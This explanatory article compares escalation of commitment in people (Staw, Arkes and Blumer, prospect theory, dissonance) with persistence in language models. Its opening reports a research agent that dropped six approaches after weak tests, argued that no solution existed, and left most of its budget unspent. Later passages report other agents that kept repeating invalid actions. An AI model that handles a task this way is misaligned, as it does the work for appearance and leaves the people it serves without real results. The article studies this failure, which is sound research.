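# Escalation of commitment in humans and language models compared

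## What are escalation of commitment and autoregressive generation?

Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a chosen course of action after evidence that it is failing. Psychologists and management researchers have studied it in people since the 1970s. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, sometimes continue with failing plans too. Most of them are autoregressive, meaning they write one small piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it, including the model's own output. Whether this makes models committed to their own words much as people are depends on how persistence works in each.

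In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had an outline and a couple of chapters. The members each privately wrote down how long a finished draft would take, and all their estimates fell between one and a half and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Fox answered that about 40% had never finished and that none of the rest had taken less than seven years. He also rated the present team slightly below average. By Kahneman's account, nobody was willing to put six more years into a project with those odds, but after debating for a few minutes they carried on. The book took eight more years, and nobody ever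 used it.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 that was given a research problem from an unpublished paper. The task was to design a detector that flags when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it has processed before. The agent considered and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left. Instead of looking for a seventh, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. AI reviewers returned "Weak Reject" in ten successive rounds, and each time the agent revised the paper without rethinking the approach. It finished with 59% of its budget for model use unspent. A researcher who worked on the original unpublished paper gave the agent's paper the lowest possible score, objecting that a few failed attempts cannot show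 that nothing would work.

The similarity between the two cases is limited. Kahneman's team could have quit at any point, but the agent had to submit a paper. The agent also gave up its first six ideas too easily, after small and weak experiments, and then held on to its fallback. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the cause was a lack of creativity or a kind of lock-in.

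### Escalation and its neighbours

Escalation of commitment is a decision to continue a course of action that somebody chose, or to put more into it, when there is evidence that it is failing. The definition covers this behaviour whatever the motive.

The sunk-cost fallacy, by contrast, is a mistake in reasoning. A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no later choice can recover, and the fallacy is to treat it as a reason to go on. Arkes and Blumer (1985) illustrate it in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* with two friends who have tickets to a football game. One won a free ticket and the other paid $12. When a blizzard begins, the one with the free ticket decides that the game is not worth going out in the storm for, but the other insists on going to avoid wasting the $12. The $12 is gone either way, so both friends face the same choice.

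People can escalate without committing the sunk cost fallacy. Kahneman's team may have continued out of optimism, or because nobody wanted to be the one to propose stopping, and neither motive depends on the year already spent. People can also commit the fallacy over a failing course they didn't choose, such as when a new manager inherits a project and finishes it because so much has gone into it.

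Persistence after bad news can also be right. IESE Insight's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* compares Concorde with Apple's Lisa computer. Britain and France kept funding Concorde, a supersonic airliner, as evidence mounted that it could never make a profit. The $10,000 Lisa failed after its launch in 1983, but its windows, menus and icons went into the Macintosh a year later. The comparison is useful but a little unfair to decision makers, who do not know at the time how their project will turn out. The outcome alone does not prove whether continuing was sensible.

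A person who gives the same answer twice, or stays with a choice when nothing new has come to light, is being consistent, not escalating. Staying put may even be rational. *Choices without preferences* (Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie, 2025) starts from the observation that people often cannot rank their options. For example, neither of two jobs may seem better, yet they may not seem exactly equal either. Suppose someone in that position takes job A, swaps it for job B because B is no worse, and then swaps B for a version of A with slightly lower pay because that is no worse than B. They end up with a plainly worse job than the one they started with. Sticking with the first choice prevents this. So a chatbot that repeats its recommendation later in a conversation is escalating only if evidence against the recommendation has come up in between.

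### When persistence is a mistake

Whether continuing is an error depends only on future costs and benefits. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guidance on appraising public spending, states that sunk costs should not affect decisions about what to do next and must be left out of appraisals.

Suppose a company has spent $8m on a project, and finishing it will cost $4m more and bring in $3m. Finishing would lose a further $1m and stopping would lose nothing further, so stopping is better by $1m. Counting the $8m does not change this, because the company ends up $9m down if it finishes and $8m down if it stops. In general, let S be the amount spent, C the cost of finishing, R the return from finishing and V whatever the company can get by stopping. Finishing leaves the company with R − C − S, and stopping leaves it with V − S. The difference is R − C − V, which does not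 depend on S.

If the forecast changes so that finishing will bring in $6m, finishing is better than cancelling by $2m, even though the project as a whole will still lose $6m. A manager who cancels it because it has been a disaster so far makes the same mistake as one who continues because so much has already been spent, since both base the decision on the past.

The V in the formula is easy to forget. *The Green Book* tells officials to ignore what they paid for a resource but to consider its other uses, such as selling it. If the company could sell the half-built project for $2.5m, stopping would again be the better choice by $0.5m, even with the improved forecast.

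The comparison should also include the value of keeping a possibility open. O’Brien and Folta (2009) argue that a firm that stays in an industry keeps the option of operating profitably later, so a calculation that omits this option makes leaving look too attractive. In the first forecast, suppose the expected $3m is really a 30% chance of $10m and a 70% chance of nothing. Committing to finish still loses $1m on average. But if a $0.5m trial would reveal the outcome, the company could run the trial and spend the $4m only if the project would bring in $10m. This plan is worth 0.3 × ($10m − $4m) − $0.5m, or $1.3m on average, so the company should run the trial before deciding whether to finish.

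Some economists go further and defend reacting to sunk costs. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that it is rational in a broad range of situations, because past spending can carry information, affect a reputation, or leave too little money or time to start something else. *Mnemonomics*, a theoretical paper, develops a version of the information argument in which an investor who has forgotten the original forecast can infer from the sum already invested that the forecast must have been good. These arguments are sound, and they are consistent with the rule, because past spending matters in each only through what it implies about future costs and returns. But they do make the fallacy harder to detect, since an observer who sees someone take past spending into account cannot immediately tell whether that person is using it as evidence or as an excuse.

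### How a chat model produces its replies

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, written P(x_t | x_1, ..., x_{t-1}), where x_t is the token at position t. Software then picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities (called sampling), adds it to the text and runs the model again.

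Suppose the text so far is "After two failed tests, the team should", and the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.55, "continue" 0.35 and everything else 0.10. If the next word is sampled from these probabilities, about one reply in three will say "continue". That word then becomes part of the text the model uses to predict what follows. Ordinary generation doesn't go back and delete it, though the model can still write a correction later. The early choice affects everything after it, so a small error can lead to larger ones.

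A conversation with a chatbot is one long text of this kind. Markers divide it into user and assistant turns, usually with the developer's instructions at the top. When the user sends a message, the software gives the model the transcript so far and a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. The text available to the model is its context. The model's parameters, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed throughout the conversation, so if the assistant recommended plan A earlier, that recommendation exists only in the transcript. A person's choice of plan A, by contrast, does not depend on a written record.

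A model computes the same probabilities from the same tokens in the same places, whoever wrote them. Researchers can therefore write a passage, called a prefill, and place it in the assistant's turn as if the model had produced it. This lets them give the model a past decision that it never made, which they can hardly do with a person. But the model would rarely have written the same passage itself, so results from prefills may not carry over to on-policy text, which is text that the tested model did generate.

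Products differ in what they keep in the context from one turn to the next. Many models write hidden reasoning before they reply, and some products remove it afterwards, so the next turn starts from a conclusion without the reasons for it. When a transcript grows too long, software may replace the older part with a summary. Memory features save notes from one conversation and insert them into later ones. For agents, *COMPASS* (2025) separates a fixed part of the context, which holds the task and tool descriptions, from a growing record of the agent's thoughts, actions and observations.

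Any of these can make a mistake persist. Google's report on its *Gemini 2.5* (2025) models describes Gemini 2.5 Pro playing an early Pokémon game in which a thirsty guard blocks the way. In later remakes, the player has to bring the guard some tea. The original game has no tea, but the model spent many hours looking for it. According to the report, false statements about a game can become established in the model's list of goals and its summaries, and may then take a very long time to undo. In the detector experiment, a software fault forced 14 restarts. At each one, the agent lost context it had built up and was directed back to its project files. If something from the past kept the agent pursuing the same approach across those restarts, much of it must have been in the files.

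After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model simply continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it further on examples of good replies, then use reinforcement learning to raise the probability of outputs that score well with human raters, with other models or on automatic checks. The assistant still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities no longer describe what would most likely come next in ordinary text. A habit of defending earlier answers, or of dropping them at the first objection, could therefore come from the human writing in the initial training, from what raters rewarded, or from the current conversation.

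### Three levels of resemblance

Two people might sit through the same football game in a blizzard, one because they love football and the other because they hate to waste a $12 ticket. They behave identically, so to tell them apart one would have to change something, such as the ticket price, and see whose determination changed. Comparing models with people poses the same problem. A model can resemble a person in how it behaves, in which conditions affect that behaviour, and in what causes it, but evidence for one of these similarities does not establish the next.

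The same behaviour is fairly easy to find. *OdysseyArena* (2026), a set of long interactive tasks for agents, includes an analysis of 47 failed runs by Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 13 of them, the agent kept repeating invalid actions despite explicit negative feedback. This resembles escalation, but the agent may have lost track of the feedback rather than persisted in spite of it, since in 27 of the 47 runs it failed to retrieve or prioritise important evidence from earlier in the task. *UltraHorizon* (2025), another test of agents on long tasks, describes "in-context locking", in which agents stay with their initial assumptions and habits. Its statistical evidence is that the entropy of one model's output, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell during the runs. Entropy would also fall if the agent were learning how its environment worked.

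The same conditions matter in people and models only if whatever strengthens or weakens persistence in people also does so in the model. Personal responsibility is the obvious condition to test, because the psychologist Barry Staw found in 1976 that business students put the most money into a failing choice when they had made it themselves. An experimenter can show a model the same failing investment and figures each time, and vary only whether the model or somebody else made the original decision. If the model invests more after its own decision, it resembles people both in persisting and in a condition that strengthens persistence.

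Even if a language model showed the same pattern of escalation as people, that would not show that the cause is the same. Arkes and Blumer attribute the sunk-cost effect to people's desire not to appear wasteful. A model has learned from human writing, which includes many accounts of managers who keep funding failing projects to protect their own decisions. It could reproduce the pattern, including the effect of personal responsibility, by continuing a familiar kind of story, without having anything that corresponds to that desire. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the suspected cause itself, for example by deleting the model's earlier justification from the context while leaving the facts in place, or by comparing the same model before and after post-training.

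## Why do people keep investing in failing choices?

Much of the research on escalation goes back to Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy*. Staw asked 240 business students to play the role of financial head at a company with falling earnings. The company could give an extra $10m for research and development to only one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. The students read each division's past performance figures, chose one division and wrote a short justification.

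They then read what had happened over the next five years. Staw randomly assigned some students to read that their division had recovered while the other kept losing money, and the rest to read the opposite. The students could then split another $20m between the divisions. A comparison group made only this second decision, after reading that someone else had made the first. The averages below are the amounts each group gave to the division that had received the original $10m.

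| Who made the first choice | Division then did well | Division then did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The student | about $9.2m | about $13m |
| Somebody else | about $8.4m | about $9.4m |

Failure raised the allocation by about $1m among students who had inherited the choice, and by nearly $4m among those who had made it. Some students may have thought that a struggling division needed research money more than a healthy one. That could explain the increase in both groups, but not why it was so much larger among the students who had made the choice.

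### Self-justification

Staw attributed escalation to self-justification, an idea he took from cognitive dissonance theory. *Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) explains that people like to think well of themselves, that a failed decision makes this harder, and that investing more gives them a chance to prove they were right all along. If this is the cause, two people who see the same figures should act differently when only one of them made the original choice.

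Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that people keep investing in failing choices to defend their original decisions. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 Californian banks over nine years and found that banks recognised and wrote off more bad loans after senior managers left. The new managers had not approved those loans, so they had no decision to defend. But they also had a selfish reason to act quickly, because losses declared early can still be blamed on the previous management.

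Responsibility is not essential to escalation, however. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, which could also occur without them. Gunia and colleagues found that people also escalate on behalf of someone else if they feel connected to that person.

Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) proposed a simpler explanation for Staw's result: people who choose a division usually think it is the better one, and may still think so after a few bad years. Suppose half of all students favour each division, and everyone gives $12m to their favourite and $8m to the other, whoever made the first decision. Students who chose for themselves will give the chosen division $12m. Students who inherited the choice will give it $10m on average, because only half of them favour it.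 The $2m difference comes entirely from preference, although it looks like an effect of responsibility. In Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' own experiments, most of the difference disappeared when they compared people who had favoured the same option. Wallis and Wallis, in *Descriptive Asymmetries In Evaluative vs Non-Evaluative Framing of The Dollar Auction*, accept the objection and avoid the problem in their small bidding experiment by having everyone choose to take part.

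Preference alone does not fully explain Staw's figures. It should raise investment after good results as well as bad ones. But after failure, participants who had made the original choice themselves invested about $3.6m more than those who had not, while after success they invested only $0.8m more.

A bigger problem is that Staw's result has been hard to repeat. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in the *Economics and Business Review*, reran the experiment with 365 Polish speakers. They found no effect of responsibility, and no sign that people who had made the first choice gave more after it failed (interaction F = 0.15, p = 0.70). Participants gave more to an earlier choice if it had done well. They call this consistent with Staw, but Staw's students gave more if the earlier choice had done badly.

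The students in Staw's original study had to justify their first choice in writing, but Białek and colleagues left this step out of their replication because writing might also help people remember the details. If defending a choice is part of what commits people to it, omitting the step would have weakened the effect.

Other attempts to replicate Staw's result have been mixed. *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm* (Singer and Singer, 1986) repeated only the condition in which Staw had found the most escalation, where people were responsible for a failure, and found none. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for Staw. FORRT's public record of replications lists one mixed result and one failed replication on its *Knee-deep in the big muddy* page. Responsibility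 probably increases escalation in some settings, but Staw's $3.6m is an unreliable estimate of how much.

### Sunk costs and the dislike of waste

Arkes and Blumer attribute the sunk-cost effect to a dislike of waste. They asked participants to imagine running an airline that had put $10m into developing a plane invisible to conventional radar. With the project 90% complete, a rival began selling a similar plane that was faster and far more economical. Of 48 participants, 41 (85%) would have spent the last 10% of the research funds to finish. Of 60 other participants asked whether to spend $1m developing such a plane from scratch, against the same rival, only 10 (17%) said yes.

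Most of this gap remained when participants judged the decision of a company they had no connection to. In that version, 64% would have finished the plane and 5% would have started it. Being in charge therefore raised the share who would finish from 64% to 85%, a much smaller effect than that of the money already spent.

Past spending also seems to make people more optimistic. On average, participants gave the almost finished plane a 41% chance of financial success, compared with 34% for the one not yet begun. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether this optimism led people to continue or people became optimistic to justify continuing.

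In a test of the effect with real money, some buyers of $15 theatre season tickets randomly received a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, while the discount groups used 3.32 and 3.29. This famous experiment provides only weak evidence. The analysis included just 54 people, and the differences were significant only on one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in one direction. The $7 discount reduced attendance barely more than the $2 discount did, and the groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays.

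Another of their experiments has a more serious problem. Participants imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Of 61 participants, 33 chose the $100 trip, and Arkes and Blumer attributed this to its larger sunk cost. But when other participants imagined winning a free trip and choosing between the two, 44 of 86 still picked the one worth $100. They had paid nothing, so sunk cost can't explain their choice. People may assume that a more expensive trip is better, even when told they would enjoy the cheaper one more.

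The dislike of waste should affect people even when nothing has failed and there is no one to blame. Arkes and Blumer tested this by asking people to imagine buying two identical ready meals, one for $3 and one for $5, and then having to throw one away. Most had no preference, but 21 chose to eat the $5 meal and 2 chose the $3 meal. None of the other explanations in this section easily accounts for this difference.

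*Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three scenarios from a later paper by Arkes and reproduced the original result in two. In one of those, participants rated avoiding waste as their most important reason. Avoiding waste cannot be the whole explanation, though, because in *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, participants were more likely to persist after putting in effort even when stopping would have wasted nothing.

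The sunk cost effect may also depend on what people have spent. Soman (2001) found that it was weaker for time than for money, and Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) set out to check this result in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) note that a series of direct replications failed to reproduce an earlier finding of the effect for mental effort, and that researchers now disagree about whether that effect exists.

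Evidence from decisions with real stakes is also mixed. Staw and Hoang (1995) studied American professional basketball, where teams take turns picking new players. Players picked early got more time on court than their performance seemed to justify, as if teams were trying to get value from an expensive choice. Camerer and Weber (1999) re-examined the question more carefully and found a smaller effect. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), cited by Białek and colleagues, found the usual sunk-cost effect when people answered hypothetical questions, but the reverse effect when the same people made actual decisions in a behavioural task.

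### Losses and the chance to break even

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory offers an explanation for continued investment that doesn't depend on pride or a dislike of waste. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. They feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, but each extra dollar lost hurts less than the one before. In a common version, a gain of x has a value of x^0.88 and a loss of x has a value of −2.25 × x^0.88.

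Suppose a company has lost $8m on a project. It can stop, or invest another $2m for a 20% chance of getting all $10m back. If it continues, its expected total loss is 0.8 × $10m, or $8m, the same as if it stops.

- If the manager still counts the $8m as a loss, stopping has a value of −2.25 × 8^0.88, or about −14.0. Continuing has a value of 0.8 × (−2.25 × 10^0.88), or about −13.7. The manager prefers to continue.
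- If the manager treats the $8m as gone and starts again from zero, stopping has a value of 0. Continuing offers a 20% chance of gaining $8m and an 80% chance of losing $2m, which has a value of 0.2 × 8^0.88 − 0.8 × 2.25 × 2^0.88, or about −2.1. The manager prefers to stop.

The two cases differ only in the reference point, since the money and the odds are the same. A manager who still counts the loss would continue even with an 18% chance of success, at which continuing loses money on average. According to prospect theory, people also find guaranteed losses especially unpleasant, which makes stopping look even worse.

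Richard Thaler used the same idea to explain why the friend with the $12 football ticket insisted on going to the game in a blizzard. Suppose the ticket price is a loss of p, the trip through the snow is a loss of c, and the pleasure of the game exactly balances c alone. Someone with a free ticket does not care whether they go. For someone who paid, the snow increases an existing loss from p to p + c. That increase hurts less than c alone, so the pleasure of the game outweighs it and the person goes.

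This explanation predicts that anyone who sees the project as in the red, including a new manager who had no part in starting it, will take risks to save it. It also predicts that people will stop escalating if continuing offers no chance of breaking even. Arkes and Blumer mention a 1956 study of horse racing that fits the theory. Bets on outsiders were most popular in the last race of the day, when many people were trying to win back their losses.

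Prospect theory fits Staw's experiment less well. His students had to spend the $20m on one division or the other, and a student who wanted to recover the company's losses could have backed the healthy division. The theory explains why people take risks after a loss, but not why they take them on the same failing project. Self-justification may explain that choice. Davis and Bobko (1986) found that responsibility had no effect on continued commitment when they presented the results in positive terms.

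### Being nearly finished

In the radar scenario, the plane that had cost a lot was also 90% complete, so participants may have cared more about finishing it than about the money already spent. Conlon and Garland (1993) tested this by varying the amount spent and the percentage completed separately. People became more willing to continue as the project neared completion, while the amount spent made little difference. Moon (2001) later found that both mattered.

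If people escalate because they want to finish, then of two projects that have cost the same and have equally poor prospects, they should favour the one closer to completion. In a review of sunk-cost experiments, Roth, Robbert and Straus (2015) separate decisions about whether to spend more on an unfinished project from decisions about whether to use something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket. The wish to finish should affect only the first kind, because the second involves no project to complete.

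Finishing a nearly complete project is often sensible because the remaining cost is usually lower. If a project costs $10m in total and will bring in $3m, finishing it loses $2m when $5m is left to spend but makes $1m when only $2m is left. To show that people care too much about completion, an experiment has to keep the remaining cost the same. In the radar scenario, both groups decided whether to spend $1m, yet most people asked to start the plane refused, while most people asked to finish it agreed.

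### Saving face and pressure from organisations

Unlike private self-justification, saving face needs an audience, so if people escalate to protect their image, they should do so less when nobody will know what they decided. Fox and Staw (1979) had participants play administrators whose policy was failing. Participants were most committed to the policy when their jobs were insecure and their superiors had opposed it from the start. In *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects*, participants persisted more when they believed their partner could see their decisions, although the researchers had not predicted this.

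A meta-analysis of escalation studies by Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles (2012) found that public evaluation of a decision and resistance from other people had little relation to escalation. Belonging to a close-knit group was more clearly related to it.

Organisations can also continue failing projects because the people who decide do not bear the losses. If finishing a project would cost $4m and offer a 25% chance of earning $8m, the company would lose $2m on average by continuing, but a manager who would be fired if the project stopped would have a strong reason to continue. Economists call this an agency problem, and Sleesman and colleagues found that it was associated with more escalation.

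In a large project, several of these causes can operate one after another. The Long Island Lighting Company announced the Shoreham nuclear power plant in the 1960s at an estimated cost of about $75m. The plant eventually cost more than $5bn and never went into commercial operation. Ross and Staw (1993) argue that the early commitment came from expected profits, and that psychological and social pressures took over as the difficulties grew. By the end, the company's survival depended on the plant. No single experiment captures a process like this, and researchers cannot tell from a case study how much each cause contributed.

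### When persistence is reasonable

Some of what researchers call escalation may not be a mistake. Bowen, in *Contrasting Perspectives on Rationality and the Analysis of Performance Outcomes*, describes a growing view among decision theorists that conclusions about managers' errors may come from the researchers' assumptions and methods. He had already pointed out in 1987 that the feedback in escalation experiments is often ambiguous. Five bad years at one of Staw's divisions might mean it was a poor investment, or that the research had not yet had time to pay off. If ambiguity is the cause, people should escalate less as the evidence becomes clearer.

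Waiting can also bring success closer. Arkes and Blumer discuss an example from Brockner and colleagues in which someone who has waited a long time for a bus considers taking a taxi. If buses come every 20 minutes and the person has waited 15, the bus is at most 5 minutes away, so it makes sense to stay. But if the route might have closed, the long wait is a reason to leave.

Protecting a reputation can also be a good reason to continue a failing project. A manager who cancels reveals that the original decision was poor, and may find it harder to get support for the next project. Continuing can be rational for the manager even when it is bad for the company. It can also be rational for the company if partners will only work with firms that see projects through, or if continuing keeps a valuable option open.

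These arguments weaken the case that Staw's students were irrational, because the students knew little about the divisions' future. The arguments do much less to explain why people want to finish a plane when a better one is already on sale, and they do not explain the ready-meal result at all.

### Which causes have the best support?

In a meta-analysis, Sleesman and colleagues found that escalation increased with sunk costs, time already invested, responsibility for the first decision, threats to a person's ego and nearness to completion. It also increased when people had expressed a preference for the original option, which fits the objection of Schulz-Hardt and colleagues. It decreased when people had information about other uses for the money or expected to regret their decision. However, most escalation experiments use hypothetical decisions, which limits what the meta-analysis can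 show about real ones.

The best-supported finding is that people are more willing to continue a project that already has money in it, at least when the project is hypothetical. The gap in the radar scenario was 69 percentage points, although nearness to completion probably accounts for part of it. Some studies of real decisions found smaller or reversed effects, which suggests that this figure should not be applied to everyday life. Prospect theory explains well why people take risks to escape a loss, but it doesn't by itself explain why they stay with the same project when others could also recover the money. The evidence for personal responsibility as a cause is weaker than its fame suggests, and the evidence for saving face is mixed.

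Neither training nor ability offers much protection against escalation in these studies. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to students taking economics who had studied sunk costs that term, and they did no better than psychology students. Białek and colleagues found that people who were good with numbers, or who tended to reflect before answering, invested much like everyone else. However, their experiment produced so little escalation that it could hardly have shown who resists it. Experience of failure may matter more. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester ran two experiments with innovation managers and found that having persisted too long with a bad project affected later escalation differently from having abandoned a good one too early.

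| Condition | Effect on escalation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The person made the original choice | Strengthens it in some studies | Large effect in Staw; none in Białek and colleagues |
| The person still prefers the original option | Strengthens it | Schulz-Hardt and colleagues; Sleesman and colleagues |
| The project has already cost a lot | Strengthens it, most clearly in hypothetical decisions | Arkes and Blumer; Sleesman and colleagues |
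| The person sees the project as a loss that could still be recovered | Strengthens it | Prospect theory; partial support from Davis and Bobko |
| The project is nearly complete | Strengthens it | Conlon and Garland; Moon |
| The person's job or image is at risk | May strengthen it | Fox and Staw; little effect of public evaluation in Sleesman and colleagues |
| The decision-maker belongs to a close-knit group | Strengthens it | Sleesman and colleagues |
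| The decision-maker gains from continuing while the organisation pays | Strengthens it | Sleesman and colleagues |
| A new person takes over | Often weakens it, but less if they feel connected to the first | Staw, Barsade and Koput; Gunia and colleagues |
| The person knows what else the money could do | Weakens it | Sleesman and colleagues |
| The person expects to regret the decision | Weakens it | Sleesman and colleagues |
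| The person has studied economics | No clear effect | Arkes and Blumer |

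## Does acting change what people believe?

Staw's explanation of escalation comes from cognitive dissonance theory, which the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. Festinger argued that people feel discomfort when their beliefs and actions conflict, and that this discomfort, called cognitive dissonance, pushes them to reduce the conflict. People can rarely undo their actions, so they often change their beliefs. If this is right, a manager who has defended a failing project may sincerely support funding it further, because defending it has improved their opinion of it.

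### Festinger's theory

*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) considers someone who believes one thing and publicly says the opposite. The belief conflicts with the statement, but any reason for making the statement, such as a payment or a threat, fits with it. The amount of dissonance depends on D / (D + C), where D is the total weight of the thoughts that conflict with the statement and C is the total weight of those that fit with it.

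Suppose a student finds a task dull but tells someone it was fun, and this conflict has a weight of 4. If the student's reasons for lying have a weight of 1, the ratio is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If the reasons have a weight of 6, the ratio is 4/(4 + 6), or 0.4. Nobody can measure these weights, so in practice the formula predicts only that people feel less pressure to believe what they say when they have better reasons for saying it. A payment just large enough to make people speak should therefore change their minds more than a larger one.

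### Three standard experiments

Festinger and Carlsmith tested this prediction with an induced-compliance experiment, in which researchers lead people to argue or act against their views and then measure their attitudes. They had 71 male Stanford students spend an hour loading spools onto a tray and turning pegs. The experimenter then told some of them that his usual assistant was away, and offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was actually a student working for the researchers, that the tasks had been enjoyable. Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know which group each student was in asked how enjoyable the tasks had been on a scale from −5 to +5.

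Students who had told no lie rated the tasks −0.45 on average. Those who had lied for $20 gave a similar rating, −0.05, but those who had lied for $1 gave +1.35. Festinger and Carlsmith had secretly recorded the conversations, and independent raters found the $20 group, if anything, slightly more persuasive. This is evidence against the explanation that the $1 group tried harder to be persuasive and convinced themselves in the process.

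The experiment was small, with 20 students in each group after exclusions, and the exclusions are also a problem. Festinger and Carlsmith dropped seven people from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Two of the seven had admitted to the woman that the tasks were boring. They were probably among the people least likely to decide they had enjoyed turning pegs, so leaving them out may have raised the $1 group's average.

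In Jack Brehm's 1956 free-choice experiment, women rated several household appliances, chose one of two to keep, and then rated them all again. On the second rating, they liked the chosen appliance more and the rejected one less. According to dissonance theory, the chosen item's faults and the rejected item's attractions conflict with the choice, so people play them down. The change should be larger when the two options are rated similarly at first, because the rejected one then has more to recommend it.

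Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills studied effort justification, the tendency to value something more for having suffered to get it. In their 1959 experiment, women students volunteered for a discussion group about sex. Some first had to go through the embarrassment of reading obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter, some read milder words, and some read nothing. All then heard a recording of the group having a deliberately tedious conversation about animal behaviour. The women who had read the obscene material rated the discussion about a fifth higher than the others did.

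Reading explicit passages might have made the women more interested in the topic. Gerard and Mathewson dealt with this in 1966 by using electric shocks instead. Severe shocks made people like a dull group more if they believed the shocks were a test for joining it, but not if they believed the shocks were unrelated to it.

A manager with a failing project has usually argued for it, chosen it over something else and worked hard on it, so all three experiments could apply. Effort justification is the closest to the sunk-cost effect, but it concerns how much people like a thing, not whether they keep spending on it. Someone who hates a project can still keep funding it to avoid wasting the money already spent.

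### Self-perception, an explanation without discomfort

In the 1960s the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that these results could be explained without discomfort. According to his self-perception theory, people often have only a vague sense of their own attitudes and infer them from their behaviour, as an outside observer would. An observer who sees a student praise a task for $20 learns nothing about the task, because the money explains the praise. If the student received only $1, the observer may conclude that the task was enjoyable, and so may the student.

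Bem described Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment to people who had not taken part and asked them to guess how much the student had enjoyed the tasks. They thought the student paid $1 had enjoyed them more than the one paid $20. These outsiders had told no lies and had no dissonance to reduce, so the pattern can arise from inference alone. The original students may have reasoned differently, because they could also remember the hour they had spent with the spools and pegs.

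Both theories predict the same attitudes, so researchers had to interfere with the discomfort to tell the theories apart. By then, instead of varying money, most of them told some participants that they could refuse to write an essay against their own views and instructed others to write it. An instruction is a good reason to write the essay, so dissonance theory predicts more attitude change among those who felt free to refuse.

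Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper added a pill to this design in 1974. The pill had no active ingredient, but they told some participants that it would make them tense, some that it would relax them, and some that it would do nothing. Among people who expected no effect, those who wrote freely moved further towards the essay's position than those who wrote under instruction. The difference disappeared among people who expected the pill to make them tense, and grew among those who expected it to relax them. Zanna and Cooper concluded that people who could blame their tension on the pill had no need to change their attitudes. Bem's theory does not predict these results, because tension plays no role in it.

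Fazio, Zanna and Cooper suggested in 1977 that dissonance theory and self-perception theory are right about different cases. They asked people to write in favour of a position more extreme than their own, which was either still acceptable to them or just beyond what they could accept. Some participants could blame any discomfort on the small booth they sat in. Being able to blame the booth removed the attitude change only for people defending a position they found unacceptable. The researchers concluded that dissonance operates when people act against their views, and self-perception when people go a little further than their views in the same direction.

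If they are right, self-perception should matter more than dissonance early in a project, because most people who argue for a project already favour it. Dissonance would become important only once the project had started to fail.

### A flaw in the free-choice experiment

More than fifty years after Brehm's study, Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the free-choice design can produce its famous result even if nobody's preferences change. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice reveals more about what someone liked all along.

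Suppose someone's true liking for album A is 6 out of 10 and for album B is 8, and neither changes. Each rating they give is one point too high or one point too low, with equal probability. A quarter of the time, A's first rating will be one point too high and B's one point too low, so both get a 7. The researcher sees a tie and asks the person to choose between them. They choose B, because they do prefer it, and then rate both albums again.

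| | True liking | First rating | Second rating, on average | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Album A (rejected) | 6 | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Album B (chosen) | 8 | 7 | 8 | +1 |

The chosen album seems to have gained a point and the rejected one to have lost one, although the person likes both as much as before. If people sometimes choose carelessly, the false effect shrinks but does not vanish. For example, if they pick B only three times in four, the average gap between the two changes is 1 point instead of 2.

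A comparison group that rates everything twice without choosing does not solve the problem. Chen and Risen explain that researchers commonly dropped participants who chose the item they had first rated lower, about a quarter of the total. People with the same tastes stayed in the comparison group because they made no choice that would have revealed them. Comparing hard choices with easy ones does not help either. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated the experiment 10,000 times with fixed preferences. Hard choices produced a clear spread between chosen and rejected items, while easy choices produced almost none, as dissonance theory predicts.

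The same mistake can occur when researchers measure a second choice instead of a second rating. Suppose a monkey picks a red sweet over a blue one and is then offered the blue one or a green one. If all six possible orders of preference are equally likely, the monkey will choose green two times out of three even if its preferences never change, because three of the orders put red above blue and two of those three also put green above blue. Researchers could mistake this for evidence that rejecting the blue sweet made the monkey like it less. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* makes a similar objection to experiments with repeated choices, and reports a new experiment that found no effect of choosing when participants had specifically compared the items.

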